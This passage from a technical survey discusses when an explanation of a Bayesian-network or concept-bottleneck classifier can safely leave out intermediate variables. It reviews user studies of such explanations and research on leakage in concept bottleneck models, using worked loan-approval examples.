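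In Kwisthout's example, a component works with probability 0.6 and is faulty with probability 0.4. A conclusion has probability 0.6 if the component works and 0.3 if it is faulty. The weighted average is 0.48, so the conclusion is more likely false than true. Confirming that the component works would raise the probability to 0.6, making the conclusion more likely true. An explanation that left out the component would not show that checking it could change the answer.

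By this test, the income judgement can't be left out for any applicant. In all four cases, knowing that income is high would lead to approval, and knowing that it is low would lead to refusal.

A less strict measure is the same-decision probability, the probability that the decision would stay the same if the unobserved variables were known. For a decision with two options and a threshold of one half, Kwisthout notes, it equals 1 exactly when the decision is MAP-independent of those variables. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) calculates it for a decision about whether a patient smokes, with a threshold of 55 per cent, and gets 83.88 per cent. The loan classifier with soft passing gives these values:

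| A, B | P(Y = 1) | Decision | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.55 | approve | 0.9 |
| 0, 1 | 0.55 | approve | 0.3 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | refuse | 0.7 |
| 0, 0 | 0.45 | refuse | 0.9 |

The first two applicants have the same probability of approval, but their approvals are not equally secure. If the lender checked the income of the applicant who is not self-employed, there is a 0.7 probability that it would find a low income and refuse the loan. An explanation that omitted income would make the two approvals look alike.

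Omitting an intermediate variable because its same-decision probability is high would be a mistake, even though this measure looks like a direct counterpart of δ. For the self-employed applicant with large savings, it is 0.9 because the classifier already assigns a high probability to their income being high, yet the high income is the main reason for the approval. The measure is better suited to deciding whether to gather more information before committing to a decision, as *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* proposes. The stricter test is safer for omissions because it considers every value of the variable, including improbable ones.

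If an intermediate variable passes the stricter test, the explanation can also omit inputs that affect the decision only through that variable. Suppose the probability of approval for self-employed applicants were 0.8 with a high income and 0.6 with a low one. Both figures lead to approval, so any average of them does too. Savings affect approval only through income, so they can't change the decision for these applicants, and the explanation can omit both variables. The shorter explanation would still hide a difference in the probability of approval, which would be 0.78 with large savings and 0.66 with small ones. That could matter if the lender also used the probability to set the interest rate.

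Omitting several variables from an explanation may be unsafe even when omitting any one of them is safe. Kwisthout gives an example with two unobserved variables, B and E, in which the network again rejects a conclusion. Learning the value of only one of them leaves the conclusion's probability at 0.44 or less, so the answer stays the same. If both are true, the probability is 0.6 and the answer changes.

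Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks*, turn this into a rule for searching. If a set of variables can change the answer, so can every larger set that contains it. Their algorithm therefore tests single variables first, combines those that made no difference into pairs and then larger sets, and stops extending a set once it changes the answer.

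The single variables need surprisingly few calculations. A variable can change the prediction if, for one of its values r and some rival output,

[P(r | rival, evidence) / P(r | prediction, evidence)] × [P(rival | evidence) / P(prediction | evidence)] > 1

For the approved loan applicant, low income has a probability of 0.2 given refusal and about 0.018 given approval, a ratio of 11. Multiplying by 0.45 / 0.55 gives 9, so income matters. With a two-valued output, running the network once for each output value is enough to test every unobserved variable this way. Testing larger sets of variables takes much more computation, because a direct check has to try every combination of values, and ten two-valued variables have 1,024 combinations.

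It may rarely be possible to leave all the intermediate variables out of an explanation. Valero-Leal and colleagues entered five observations into a published network about car insurance and treated each of the 22 other variables in turn as the output. The observations fully determined one of them. The unobserved variables could change the answer for 19 of the others, but not for the remaining two.

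Kwisthout and Schroeder (2024), in *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*, tested a graded score that measures how often changing an intermediate variable would change the answer, across combinations of the other intermediate variables. They treated variables that scored below 0.1 as irrelevant, and their algorithm gave these variables random values instead of summing over them. Compared with exact calculation, it got an average of 0.56 out of five output variables wrong on one network and 1.84 out of five on another. These errors show that variables with low individual scores can still affect the answer together. The figures don't measure how often a shortened explanation would mislead readers, because random values do more damage than leaving a variable out of an explanation.

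### Deciding what to leave out

MAP-independence protects the decision, but it doesn't cover missing links such as the one from employment to approval. The following procedure checks both kinds of omission:

1. List the changes that the reader may want to consider, including corrections to intermediate variables, and decide how large an error is acceptable.
2. Start from the full explanation and choose a set of links or variables to omit. Try all the links from one variable together as well as separately, because their effects may cancel.
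3. Work out what the shortened explanation implies for each change on the list, with missing links keeping their current values as in the table above.
4. Run the classifier on the same changes. If a result differs by more than the acceptable error, reject the omission.
5. If the explanation omits intermediate variables, test them as a set for MAP-independence. If they fail, restore at least one of them or warn the reader that the decision could change once their values are known.
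6. State what the explanation leaves out and which changes the check covered.

Four links allow 16 explanations, but 20 links allow more than a million. For a large classifier, one can test only some omissions on a sample of changes and report the error rate, which is weaker than a guarantee.

What is lost depends heavily on the reader's purpose. If the approved applicant only wants to know which inputs secured the loan, "large savings were sufficient" gives the right decision for every change of inputs. But it fails step 5, so the lender should add that the approval relies on an estimate of income. If the applicant asks what would happen if the lender checked that estimate, the explanation needs the links from savings to income and from income to approval. Those two links lead to the right decision for every combination of inputs, and when the lender corrects the income judgement. An auditor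 who wants to know how the lender treats self-employment needs all four links. With income held at high, removing self-employment raises the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.9, while the two-link explanation implies that it stays at 0.6. Restoring only the direct link would still mislead the auditor, because it would imply that the applicant's probability of approval would rise to 0.85 without self-employment.

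## What people understand from explanations with intermediate variables

The checks in the previous section assume that readers combine the links in an explanation correctly. Several researchers have tried such explanations on people, but they measured different things:

- Liking covers ratings of clarity and usefulness, and how well people feel they understand.
- Trust is how far people say they would rely on the system.
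- Predicting the model means working out what the classifier would do if an input or an intermediate variable changed.
- Better decisions are improvements in people's own answers, which includes rejecting the system's advice when it is wrong.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, the approved loan applicant might like and trust the misleading explanation that leaves out the direct penalty for self-employment. Albini and colleagues give a medical example in which a system lists a high blood value as a reason for predicting a disease, although a low value would have led to the same prediction. A patient who never finds this out will keep trusting a system that misled them, while one who lowers the value and gets the same prediction may lose trust in a correct diagnosis.

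### Diagnoses and risk estimates

Suermondt and Cooper tested the explanation program INSITE with six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students. Each participant read ten short cases, listed possible diagnoses and chose a next action. They then consulted ALARM, a 37-variable network for interpreting monitor readings during surgery, and answered again. In half of the cases they saw only the network's conclusions, and in the other half they could also ask INSITE to explain them. This produced 65 assessments with explanations available and 65 without. An anaesthesiologist who had not worked on either program judged the answers.

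| Change after using the computer | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| wrong share of the diagnoses grew | 6 | 0 |
| wrong share of the diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
| at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| participant acted more confidently | 19 | 31 |
| participant acted less confidently | 10 | 4 |

The explanations mainly kept people from adding wrong diagnoses. Suermondt and Cooper report p-values of 0.01 for the first row and 0.03 for the third. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. These figures match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test gives 0.03 and 0.06. Both tests treat the 130 assessments as independent, although each participant supplied ten. The evidence is therefore weaker than these p-values would normally indicate.

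The result on confidence depends on how confidence is measured. The table uses the anaesthesiologist's judgement of the planned actions, for which the difference is just significant at the 5 per cent level. A simpler measure, based on whether participants chose to keep monitoring, seek information, narrow down the problem or treat it, showed no significant difference.

To avoid misleading the participants, Suermondt and Cooper chose ten cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first. They acknowledge that participants who performed better in the trial were therefore also agreeing more closely with the computer. An explanation could have produced the same result by making the network more persuasive without helping anyone understand it.

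Kyrimi and colleagues used a similar design to test their three-level explanation, which lists the significant findings first and adds intermediate variables at the second and third levels. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten trauma patients for coagulopathy, a clotting disorder. They then saw the model's prediction for every patient, with an explanation for half of the patients. Again, the researchers used only cases that the model had classified correctly.

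Clinicians' assessments changed after they saw the model's output (p = 0.003), but that comparison includes the cases without explanations. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians estimated a higher risk with the explanation than without it (p = 0.048). For the other patients, Kyrimi and colleagues found no evidence that the explanation lowered the estimated risk (p = 0.98). The explanation did not change what clinicians planned to do next, and they did not rate the model as significantly more useful for confirming or revising their assessments when it came with an explanation.

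The result for patients with coagulopathy is the only significant one among five comparisons between cases with and without explanations, so it could easily be due to chance. Kyrimi and colleagues state their hypotheses in one direction but don't say whether these tests were one-sided. If they were, the p-value of 0.98 for patients without coagulopathy means that clinicians' estimates for them tended to be higher with the explanation. The explanation would then have raised estimates for both groups, making them better for patients with coagulopathy and worse for those without. One clinician did comment that the weighting leaned towards a greater chance of coagulopathy.

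Kyrimi and colleagues also compared the explanations with the clinicians' own reasons. In 71 per cent of responses, the explanation included at least half the factors the clinician had named. They did not penalise extra factors, so an explanation that listed every finding would have scored 100 per cent. The result therefore does not show that the method's reasoning matched the clinicians'.

### Trust and readiness to disagree

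Suermondt and Cooper's trial, as published, doesn't support Chajewska and Halpern's summary of it, in which medical students trusted the system more when it explained its diagnosis and were also more confident about disagreeing when the explanation was inadequate. Suermondt and Cooper did not ask about trust, and nearly half of their participants were residents. They measured participants' confidence in their own clinical actions. Because the network was right every time, they could not test whether an explanation helps people reject a wrong diagnosis. They leave this question for future work, and ask whether explanations might instead create false confidence in wrong conclusions.

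The closest result in the trial is that participants rated ALARM's model as too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that the explanations showed participants how many possibilities the network left out. They call the difference significant, but its p-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a clear difference would show only that people had become more critical of the model, not that they could tell its good advice from its bad.

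Kyrimi and colleagues asked experienced clinicians to rate their trust on a seven-point scale and found no evidence that explanations increased it (p = 0.82). The choice of cases may have contributed, since the predictions nearly always matched what the clinicians expected. One clinician wrote that the tool was "reassuring when agrees with my prediction". A reader can have this kind of trust without following the explanation, because it comes from agreeing with the result.

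### Feeling that one understands

Sevilla and colleagues compared their factor arguments with the three-level explanation. The 25 participants came from their professional network and worked in computing and engineering, although the researchers describe the study as an evaluation in the medical domain. Only two participants had experience with Bayesian networks. The researchers dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. The rest each saw two of three scenarios from Asia, a small teaching network about lung disease, and rated three presentations from 1 to 5.

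| Presentation | Easy to follow | Helped me understand | Votes for best understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in probability only | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| three-level explanation | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

Factor arguments scored significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding, but not significantly higher than the simplest presentation for ease of reading. All three presentations included pictures of the network, and the simplest one showed it before and after the evidence was added. People could already see the intermediate variables in these pictures, so the advantage of factor arguments came from tracing a route through those variables. Participants didn't have to answer questions about the network, so the study measured only how well they felt they understood.

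One of the study's screens suggests why the three-level explanation did badly. A patient has an abnormal X-ray and no shortness of breath, and the probability that they do not have bronchitis rises from 55.0 to 80.7 per cent. The explanation lists the absence of breathlessness as the only significant finding. It then reports that the probability of having neither tuberculosis nor cancer has fallen by 23.9 percentage points, with no significant factor supporting the fall. The obvious reason is the abnormal X-ray, but the method had already dropped it because it had too little effect on the probability of bronchitis. Some participants complained that they could not see why the explanation ignored some of the evidence.

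In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) tried factor arguments on a larger and more varied group. They recruited 124 people online, gave them a short introduction to Bayesian networks and tested them with five questions. After removing people who answered carelessly, finished too quickly or got more than one question wrong, they analysed 88 responses.

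Each participant considered one car accident. In one scenario, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about 10,000 dollars. This evidence raised the network's probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Participants first saw this prediction with diagrams of the network before and after the evidence, and then saw two explanatory paths. One path ran through the severity of the accident. The brakes made a mild accident more likely, while the medical costs made a severe one more likely.

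Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their design can't establish this. Participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, so the ratings can't be compared to measure a change. Everyone saw the explanation second, and no comparison group spent the same time studying the prediction without one. Most participants had also found the prediction clear and justified before it was explained, although they still wanted an explanation.

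*Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), a survey about four ways of explaining Bayesian networks, also uses self-rated understanding as its measure. Such ratings can help a designer choose between two presentations, but people can feel they understand a classifier and still predict its behaviour wrongly.

### Reading support and attack arrows

Albini and colleagues came closest to testing people's predictions. They recruited 72 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 40 who passed attention checks. The study's classifier recommends a control mode for landing a space shuttle from six inputs, such as wind strength and sky condition. Participants saw a diagram with the classifier's probability for its recommendation. In each of six questions, the researchers added an arrow to the diagram, and participants said how they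 expected the probability to change. A green arrow with a plus sign marked a support, and a red one with a minus sign marked an attack.

Most answers matched the intended reading, in which supports raise the probability and attacks lower it. People who answered all six questions in the same way were more likely to agree with this reading. These results are reassuring about the notation, but the colours and signs gave strong hints. The question also differs from the dialectical test, which concerns what happens when a variable takes another value, whereas adding an arrow to a diagram only displays an influence that the classifier already has.

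The classifier was a naive Bayes model with no intermediate variables, so the study didn't test whether people can follow a chain of arrows. That is harder, as the example of the refused loan applicant with small savings shows. Self-employment attacks the judgement of low income, and low income supports refusal. To work out the effect of removing self-employment along this path, the reader must see that removing an attack makes low income more probable, which makes refusal more probable. Self-employment also supports refusal directly, so removing it makes refusal less probable through that link, and the labels don't give the size of either effect.

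Albini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would need participants who can appreciate the classifier's structure to test whether people value links that match it. Results from the quiz by Babakov and colleagues suggest that many lay readers would need help with this. After the introduction, about 85 per cent of quiz takers knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows, but only 65 per cent could pick out an example of a node. Some instead chose an arrow or the probability that a patient has lung cancer.

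### Length, format and expertise

Readers often complained about length. The clinicians in Kyrimi and colleagues' study liked the first level of the explanation but found the third too wordy and complicated. They also disliked the phrase "partially support", and one wondered why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level but only partially supporting at the third. In Sevilla and colleagues' study, some participants thought factor arguments contained too much detail, while others found the detail useful.

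These comments don't show how much harder an explanation becomes with each added variable, and none of the researchers varied only the number of intermediate variables. Babakov and colleagues showed each participant only part of a network and one accident to limit the effort required, but the median participant still took 31 minutes to finish the study.

None of these studies compared text and diagrams separately. Kyrimi and colleagues' explanation used only words, and clinicians asked for colour and graphics. Sevilla and colleagues' participants found the pictures very helpful. Some of Babakov and colleagues' participants said the written text helped them understand the most, and some found the flowcharts overwhelming.

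Combining the two formats creates a further problem if they don't match. In the car accident study, the text described the effect of each step, but the diagram often showed only the final probabilities after all the evidence. For example, the text described the path through accident severity as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage, while the overall probability had more than quadrupled. Participants asked for diagrams that change step by step, with numbers for each change. These diagrams would also show how much of the total change came from each path.

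There is even less evidence on the effect of expertise. In Suermondt and Cooper's trial, wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list in six assessments without explanations, three by students and three by residents, which is far too few to compare the groups. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that less experienced clinicians might benefit more than the clinicians in their study did, but they did not test this. Both clinicians and engineers found the three-level explanation's wording for factors that do or don't support a change unclear, which suggests that the wording is at fault and that medical knowledge doesn't make up for it.

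### An experiment to test intermediate variables

None of these studies compared explanations of the same model with and without its intermediate variables. Suermondt and Cooper compared a whole explanation system with no explanations, and Kyrimi and colleagues compared all three levels of explanation with no explanation. A benefit in either trial could have come from the list of important findings, which an input-output explanation also provides. Orlowska surveyed ten clinicians to compare their perceptions of a Bayesian network, Shapley values and a tree-based explanation method, but perceptions can't show whether intermediate variables improve predictions or decisions.

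| Study | Liking | Trust | Predicting the model | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suermondt and Cooper | yes | no | no | yes, on written cases |
| Kyrimi and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes, on written cases |
| Sevilla and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Babakov and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Albini and colleagues | no | no | only the effect of adding an arrow | no |

The three-level explanation would make a direct test easy to set up. One group could see only the prediction, another only the first level, and a third the first two levels. The group that sees only the first level should get extra text about the findings, so that a difference between the groups does not simply reflect how much each group read.

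A study with lay participants could use a loan classifier. Participants would read an explanation and then predict what the classifier would do with a changed application. Some questions should change only the inputs, because questions about income favour the group that has seen the income judgement. For example, if the lender found that the approved applicant's income was low, the probability of approval would fall to 0.1, and nobody could work that out from the effects of employment and savings alone. The shorter explanation, which leaves out income, might do better on questions about inputs. It could state that changing employment alone makes no difference, whereas readers of the longer one would have to add +0.30 and −0.30.

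An experiment that tests participants' decisions would also need to give them information that the classifier lacks, such as a payslip, and include cases in which the classifier is wrong. The cases should cover all four combinations of a right or wrong income judgement with a right or wrong final decision. If the classifier wrongly judges income to be high and approves a loan that the applicant can't repay, someone who sees the income judgement could catch the mistake. But if the income judgement is wrong and the final decision is still right, seeing the error might lead people to reject the right decision. The experiment should measure both effects, and record trust separately.

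Such an experiment would need more people than most earlier ones had. If 60 per cent of predictions are correct with the shorter explanation and 70 per cent with the longer one, detecting this difference four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level would require about 356 people in each group, with one question per person. If each person answers ten questions, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, it would require about 100 per group. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with three or six intermediate variables, with diagrams instead of text, and with loan officers instead of lay readers.

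## Neural classifiers built around named intermediate variables

All the explanations so far rely on intermediate variables that a reader can recognise by name. A neural network computes thousands of quantities between its input and its output, but most are activations of units that nobody has named. An explanation can mention a judgement about income only if the designers have built in a variable for it. The best-known design with named intermediate variables is the concept bottleneck model. One network predicts concepts, which are properties that people have names for, and a second model predicts the label from the concepts alone. Together they form a chain classifier whose intermediate variables are the concepts.

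### Two functions and a way to correct them

Researchers had used similar designs in 2009 to recognise faces and animals. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea for modern networks. A function g turns the input x into predicted concepts, and a function f turns those concepts into a predicted label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Designers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalising the network during training for predicting concepts incorrectly. Only the training cases need recorded concept values.

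Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two functions:

- Independent training fits g to the recorded concepts and, separately, fits f to the recorded concepts and labels. In use, f then receives predictions instead of the true values it learned from.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, which is the idea behind nested stacking in classifier chains.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves the labels.

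A person can correct a concept and see how the label changes:

1. Compare the predicted concepts with the case, and find one that is wrong. A radiologist might see that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image.
2. Replace the predicted value with the true one.
3. Run f again on the corrected list.

The lender in the earlier example did the same by setting M = 1 after an applicant proved a high income. The second step is harder if f receives logits (log odds), because no finite logit means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

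Of the networks tested, the one that predicts concepts and labels side by side had the lowest error rate on bird photographs, 16.2 per cent. However, correcting its predicted concepts doesn't change the label, because the label doesn't depend on them.

### Accuracy with and without corrections

The original experiments used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten concepts and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 concepts. On the X-rays, the joint and sequential models had a root mean square error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified the species in 17.5 per cent of photographs, the joint model in 19.9 per cent and the other two in about 24 per cent.

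Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts. Independent models benefited most because their second function was trained on true concept values. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when true concept values replaced its predicted ones.

For these tests, Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the data sets' records instead of asking radiologists or birdwatchers to make them. The bird records gave every member of a species the same concepts, so the researchers call the bird results optimistic.

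In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared newer designs on photographs of the same birds and of 50 kinds of animal. They also removed most of the concepts to test the models with an incomplete set. The hard model passes on only yes or no for each concept, while the embedding model passes on a list of numbers for each. The stochastic model also passes on yes or no but learns which concepts tend to occur together, and the residual model adds 20 unnamed variables to the stochastic one. The table shows how often each model got the label right before any corrections.

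| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| hard | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| embedding | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| residual | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

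With a complete list of concepts, the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy here. The comparison on birds favours the bottleneck, though, because this ordinary network is much weaker than the one from 2020, which got 82.5 per cent right. The ordinary network uses no concepts, yet it also scores 3.8 points lower in the second column than in the first, so differences of a few points between those columns may come from the training set-up. The hard and stochastic models lose far too much accuracy on incomplete lists for the training set-up to explain it.

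Correcting concepts still improves the newer models. With 22 bird concepts, correcting all of them raises the residual model's accuracy from 68.2 per cent to above 90 per cent.

In the last column, a linear classifier given the true values of all nine animal concepts reaches only 76.2 per cent accuracy. A more complicated classifier would hardly help, since a linear one can already assign each combination of yes-or-no values to its own class. Yet the embedding model reaches 91.9 per cent with the same nine concepts, so its embeddings must carry information beyond those yes-or-no values.

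### Leakage

Leakage occurs when predicted concepts carry information about the label, or about one another, that the true concepts do not. Suppose a lender trains a network to predict repayment, with high income as its only concept. Every applicant in the data has a high income, and half of them repay. The network gives the concept a score of 0.60 for those who repay and 0.55 for those who don't.

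Both scores are above one half, so the network correctly classifies every income as high. The second model can also get every label right by predicting repayment whenever the score exceeds 0.575. But the explanation for both groups is "income judged high", which does not account for the difference between them.

If the lender checks the payslips and enters 1 for every applicant, the second model predicts that everyone will repay, and its accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent. Entering the 95th percentile, 0.60, has the same effect. The lender has entered only true information, but this erases the small difference in scores that the model relied on.

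With soft passing, a Bayesian network can also pass on a probability of 0.55 or 0.60, but it uses that number only to weight its outputs for high and low income. Raising the probability by 0.05 can therefore change the output by at most 0.05, which could change a close decision but could not turn near-certain default into near-certain repayment. The second function of a neural model has no such limit and can treat 0.55 and 0.60 as codes for two unrelated messages.

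Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when training did not encourage it. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed all the fours and fives, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no" and was useless for the task. They also trained the concept network first, without the odd and even labels. The second model, which predicted odd or even from the concept network's outputs, was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected without leakage.

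One proposed explanation is that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so the scores contain information about the shape of every digit, including those that are clearly not fours. An explanation based on this model would suggest that being a four or a five helps determine whether other digits are odd.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept c with predicted score ĉ and label y, the concepts-task leakage is

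CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label. In the repayment example, the true concept is the same for everyone and reveals nothing, while the score reveals the label completely. CTL is therefore 1, its maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

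A model can have this problem even when its concept accuracy is high. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic pictures of shapes, one with λ set to 0.1 and the other with λ set to 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, the first model still labelled every picture correctly, but the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

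*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure of leakage, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. If the linear classifier in the table is the benchmark, the embedding model has 15.7 points of leakage on animals with nine concepts. On birds with 22 concepts it has none by this measure, because its accuracy is 64.8 per cent and the benchmark's is 84.9 per cent. Yet it beats the hard model there by 17 points, even though the two predict the concepts about equally well. The measure can prove that leakage exists but can't rule it out in a model that makes many other mistakes.

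A model can also have a low leakage score even though its concepts don't explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based one, from one training run each. The energy-based model's score is so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

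### What reduces leakage, and the cost

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four design choices: too little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, scores that can hold more information than the concept needs, an incomplete list of concepts, and a second function too simple for the task. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear second function for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values made the label predictions worse.

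Passing on only yes or no removes the hidden message in the repayment example, because 0.55 and 0.60 both become "yes". In Parisini and colleagues' tests, models that combined hard passing with independent training had leakage scores close to zero. How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the list of concepts is complete. In the 2026 comparison, the hard model was within a point of the embedding model when the list was complete, but 17 points behind on birds and 24 behind on animals when the list was incomplete. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), independent training lowers accuracy further because the two functions can't adapt to each other.

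A large enough set of yes-or-no concepts can carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless random concepts, each reduced to yes or no, captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for concept scores. If a straight boundary can separate the classes in the network's representation of the images, enough random concepts will very probably preserve that separation, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the representation's dimensions. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore poor evidence that their names mean anything. The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a decision tree, where each branching point uses only its own few concepts.

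Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage must be inaccurate, and it explains no more than a leaky model that uses the same concepts correctly. He adds a training penalty for labels the model gets wrong after true values replace all its predicted concepts. A model trained this way, with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed variables, responded well to corrections and got 73.3 per cent of species right, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model without leakage.

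The two models also used the concepts similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.45. This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their role, but it doesn't measure how much each decision depends on the 500 unnamed variables, whose many small weights could together outweigh five large ones.

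Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses, advising against a concept-based model if the true concepts don't predict the label well and no more concepts are available. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts records, so the network may encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

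Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is strongest when the additional information sits in separate, explicitly unnamed variables. An explanation can then attribute part of the decision to those variables, which leaves it incomplete but correct. If the tumour grade variable carries the same information, the explanation is wrong about what the grade contributed. Separate variables can, however, let the model bypass the named concepts. When Marcou and colleagues gave their model 500 unnamed variables without the extra penalty, correcting the concepts hardly changed its accuracy, because it could predict the label without them. With the penalty, corrections worked about as well as with 20 unnamed variables.

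### Concepts that depend on one another

A basic bottleneck treats each correction in isolation. If a user tells it that a bird is mainly yellow, it does not raise the probability of a yellow crown. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by predicting a joint normal distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. After a correction to concept i, the mean for concept j becomes

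new μⱼ = μⱼ + (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (corrected logit of i − μᵢ)

Suppose "mainly yellow" has a mean logit of −1 and "yellow crown" has a mean logit of 0, a probability of 0.50. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If the user's correction moves the "mainly yellow" logit to 1.5, the model raises the mean for "yellow crown" to 0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, a probability of 0.82.

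To correct a concept's logit, Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose a value that always moves it towards the truth but stays within a plausible range. If the model was already more confident than the 95th percentile, setting the logit to that percentile would lower it and shift the related concepts in the wrong direction.

The model then draws many yes-or-no combinations from this distribution and averages the resulting label predictions. This approximates the sum that a Bayesian network computes over its unobserved variables. Averaging preserves the uncertainty about the concepts, even though the second function receives only yes-or-no values.

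Before any corrections, the stochastic model identified 69.9 per cent of bird species correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for a hard model. It also gained more from the first few corrections, which matter most in practice because few users will check all 112 concepts. An earlier design, which predicts each concept using the ones before it, like a classifier chain, also captures dependencies between concepts but took 15 times as long to make predictions.

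A covariance has no direction and describes only a linear relation between two logits. It can't represent the earlier example of a light that comes on exactly when two switches match, because neither switch alone is correlated with the light. A Bayesian network can represent this example with one table.

Other models connect the concepts with arrows. Marcou and colleagues describe causal concept graph models, in which a correction spreads through a causal graph. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) presents a model that learns the arrows from data, and proves that they never form a cycle. The model can represent any acyclic graph of the concepts, but the learned arrows are not necessarily causal.

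*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the model most similar to the networks in earlier sections. One of its examples predicts shortness of breath using the graph of Asia, the teaching network about lung disease. The model keeps only concepts from which a path of arrows leads to the label. It discards an abnormal X-ray, which is an effect of lung disease and has no path to shortness of breath. A Bayesian network would use the X-ray as evidence of lung disease, and so raise the probability of shortness of breath.

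A correction to an intermediate variable can be treated as an intervention or as evidence. If a doctor corrects "lung cancer" to "yes" and the model treats this as an intervention, it updates the probabilities of cancer's effects but not the probability that the patient smokes. A Bayesian network that treats the correction as evidence updates both. Treating it as evidence is usually better, because the doctor has learned something about the patient rather than changed the patient's condition.

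### What a concept's name guarantees

In a bottleneck without side routes, the label depends on the input only through the concept scores. An explanation that links those concepts to the label therefore passes the structural test of descriptive accuracy, which checks that its links exist in the classifier. The test does not check whether a score contains only information about the concept it is named after. In the repayment example, the link from income to repayment is real, but the information it carries isn't about income.

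The loan classifier's income variable has a stronger guarantee. The classifier's tables list every value income can take and how each affects approval. Once employment is known and the lender has set income to high, nothing else about the applicant can change the probability of approval. A hard bottleneck gives a similar guarantee for the step from concepts to label, as long as the reader can see all the concepts it passes on. A bottleneck that passes on scores does not, because two cases with the same true concepts can have different scores and get different labels.

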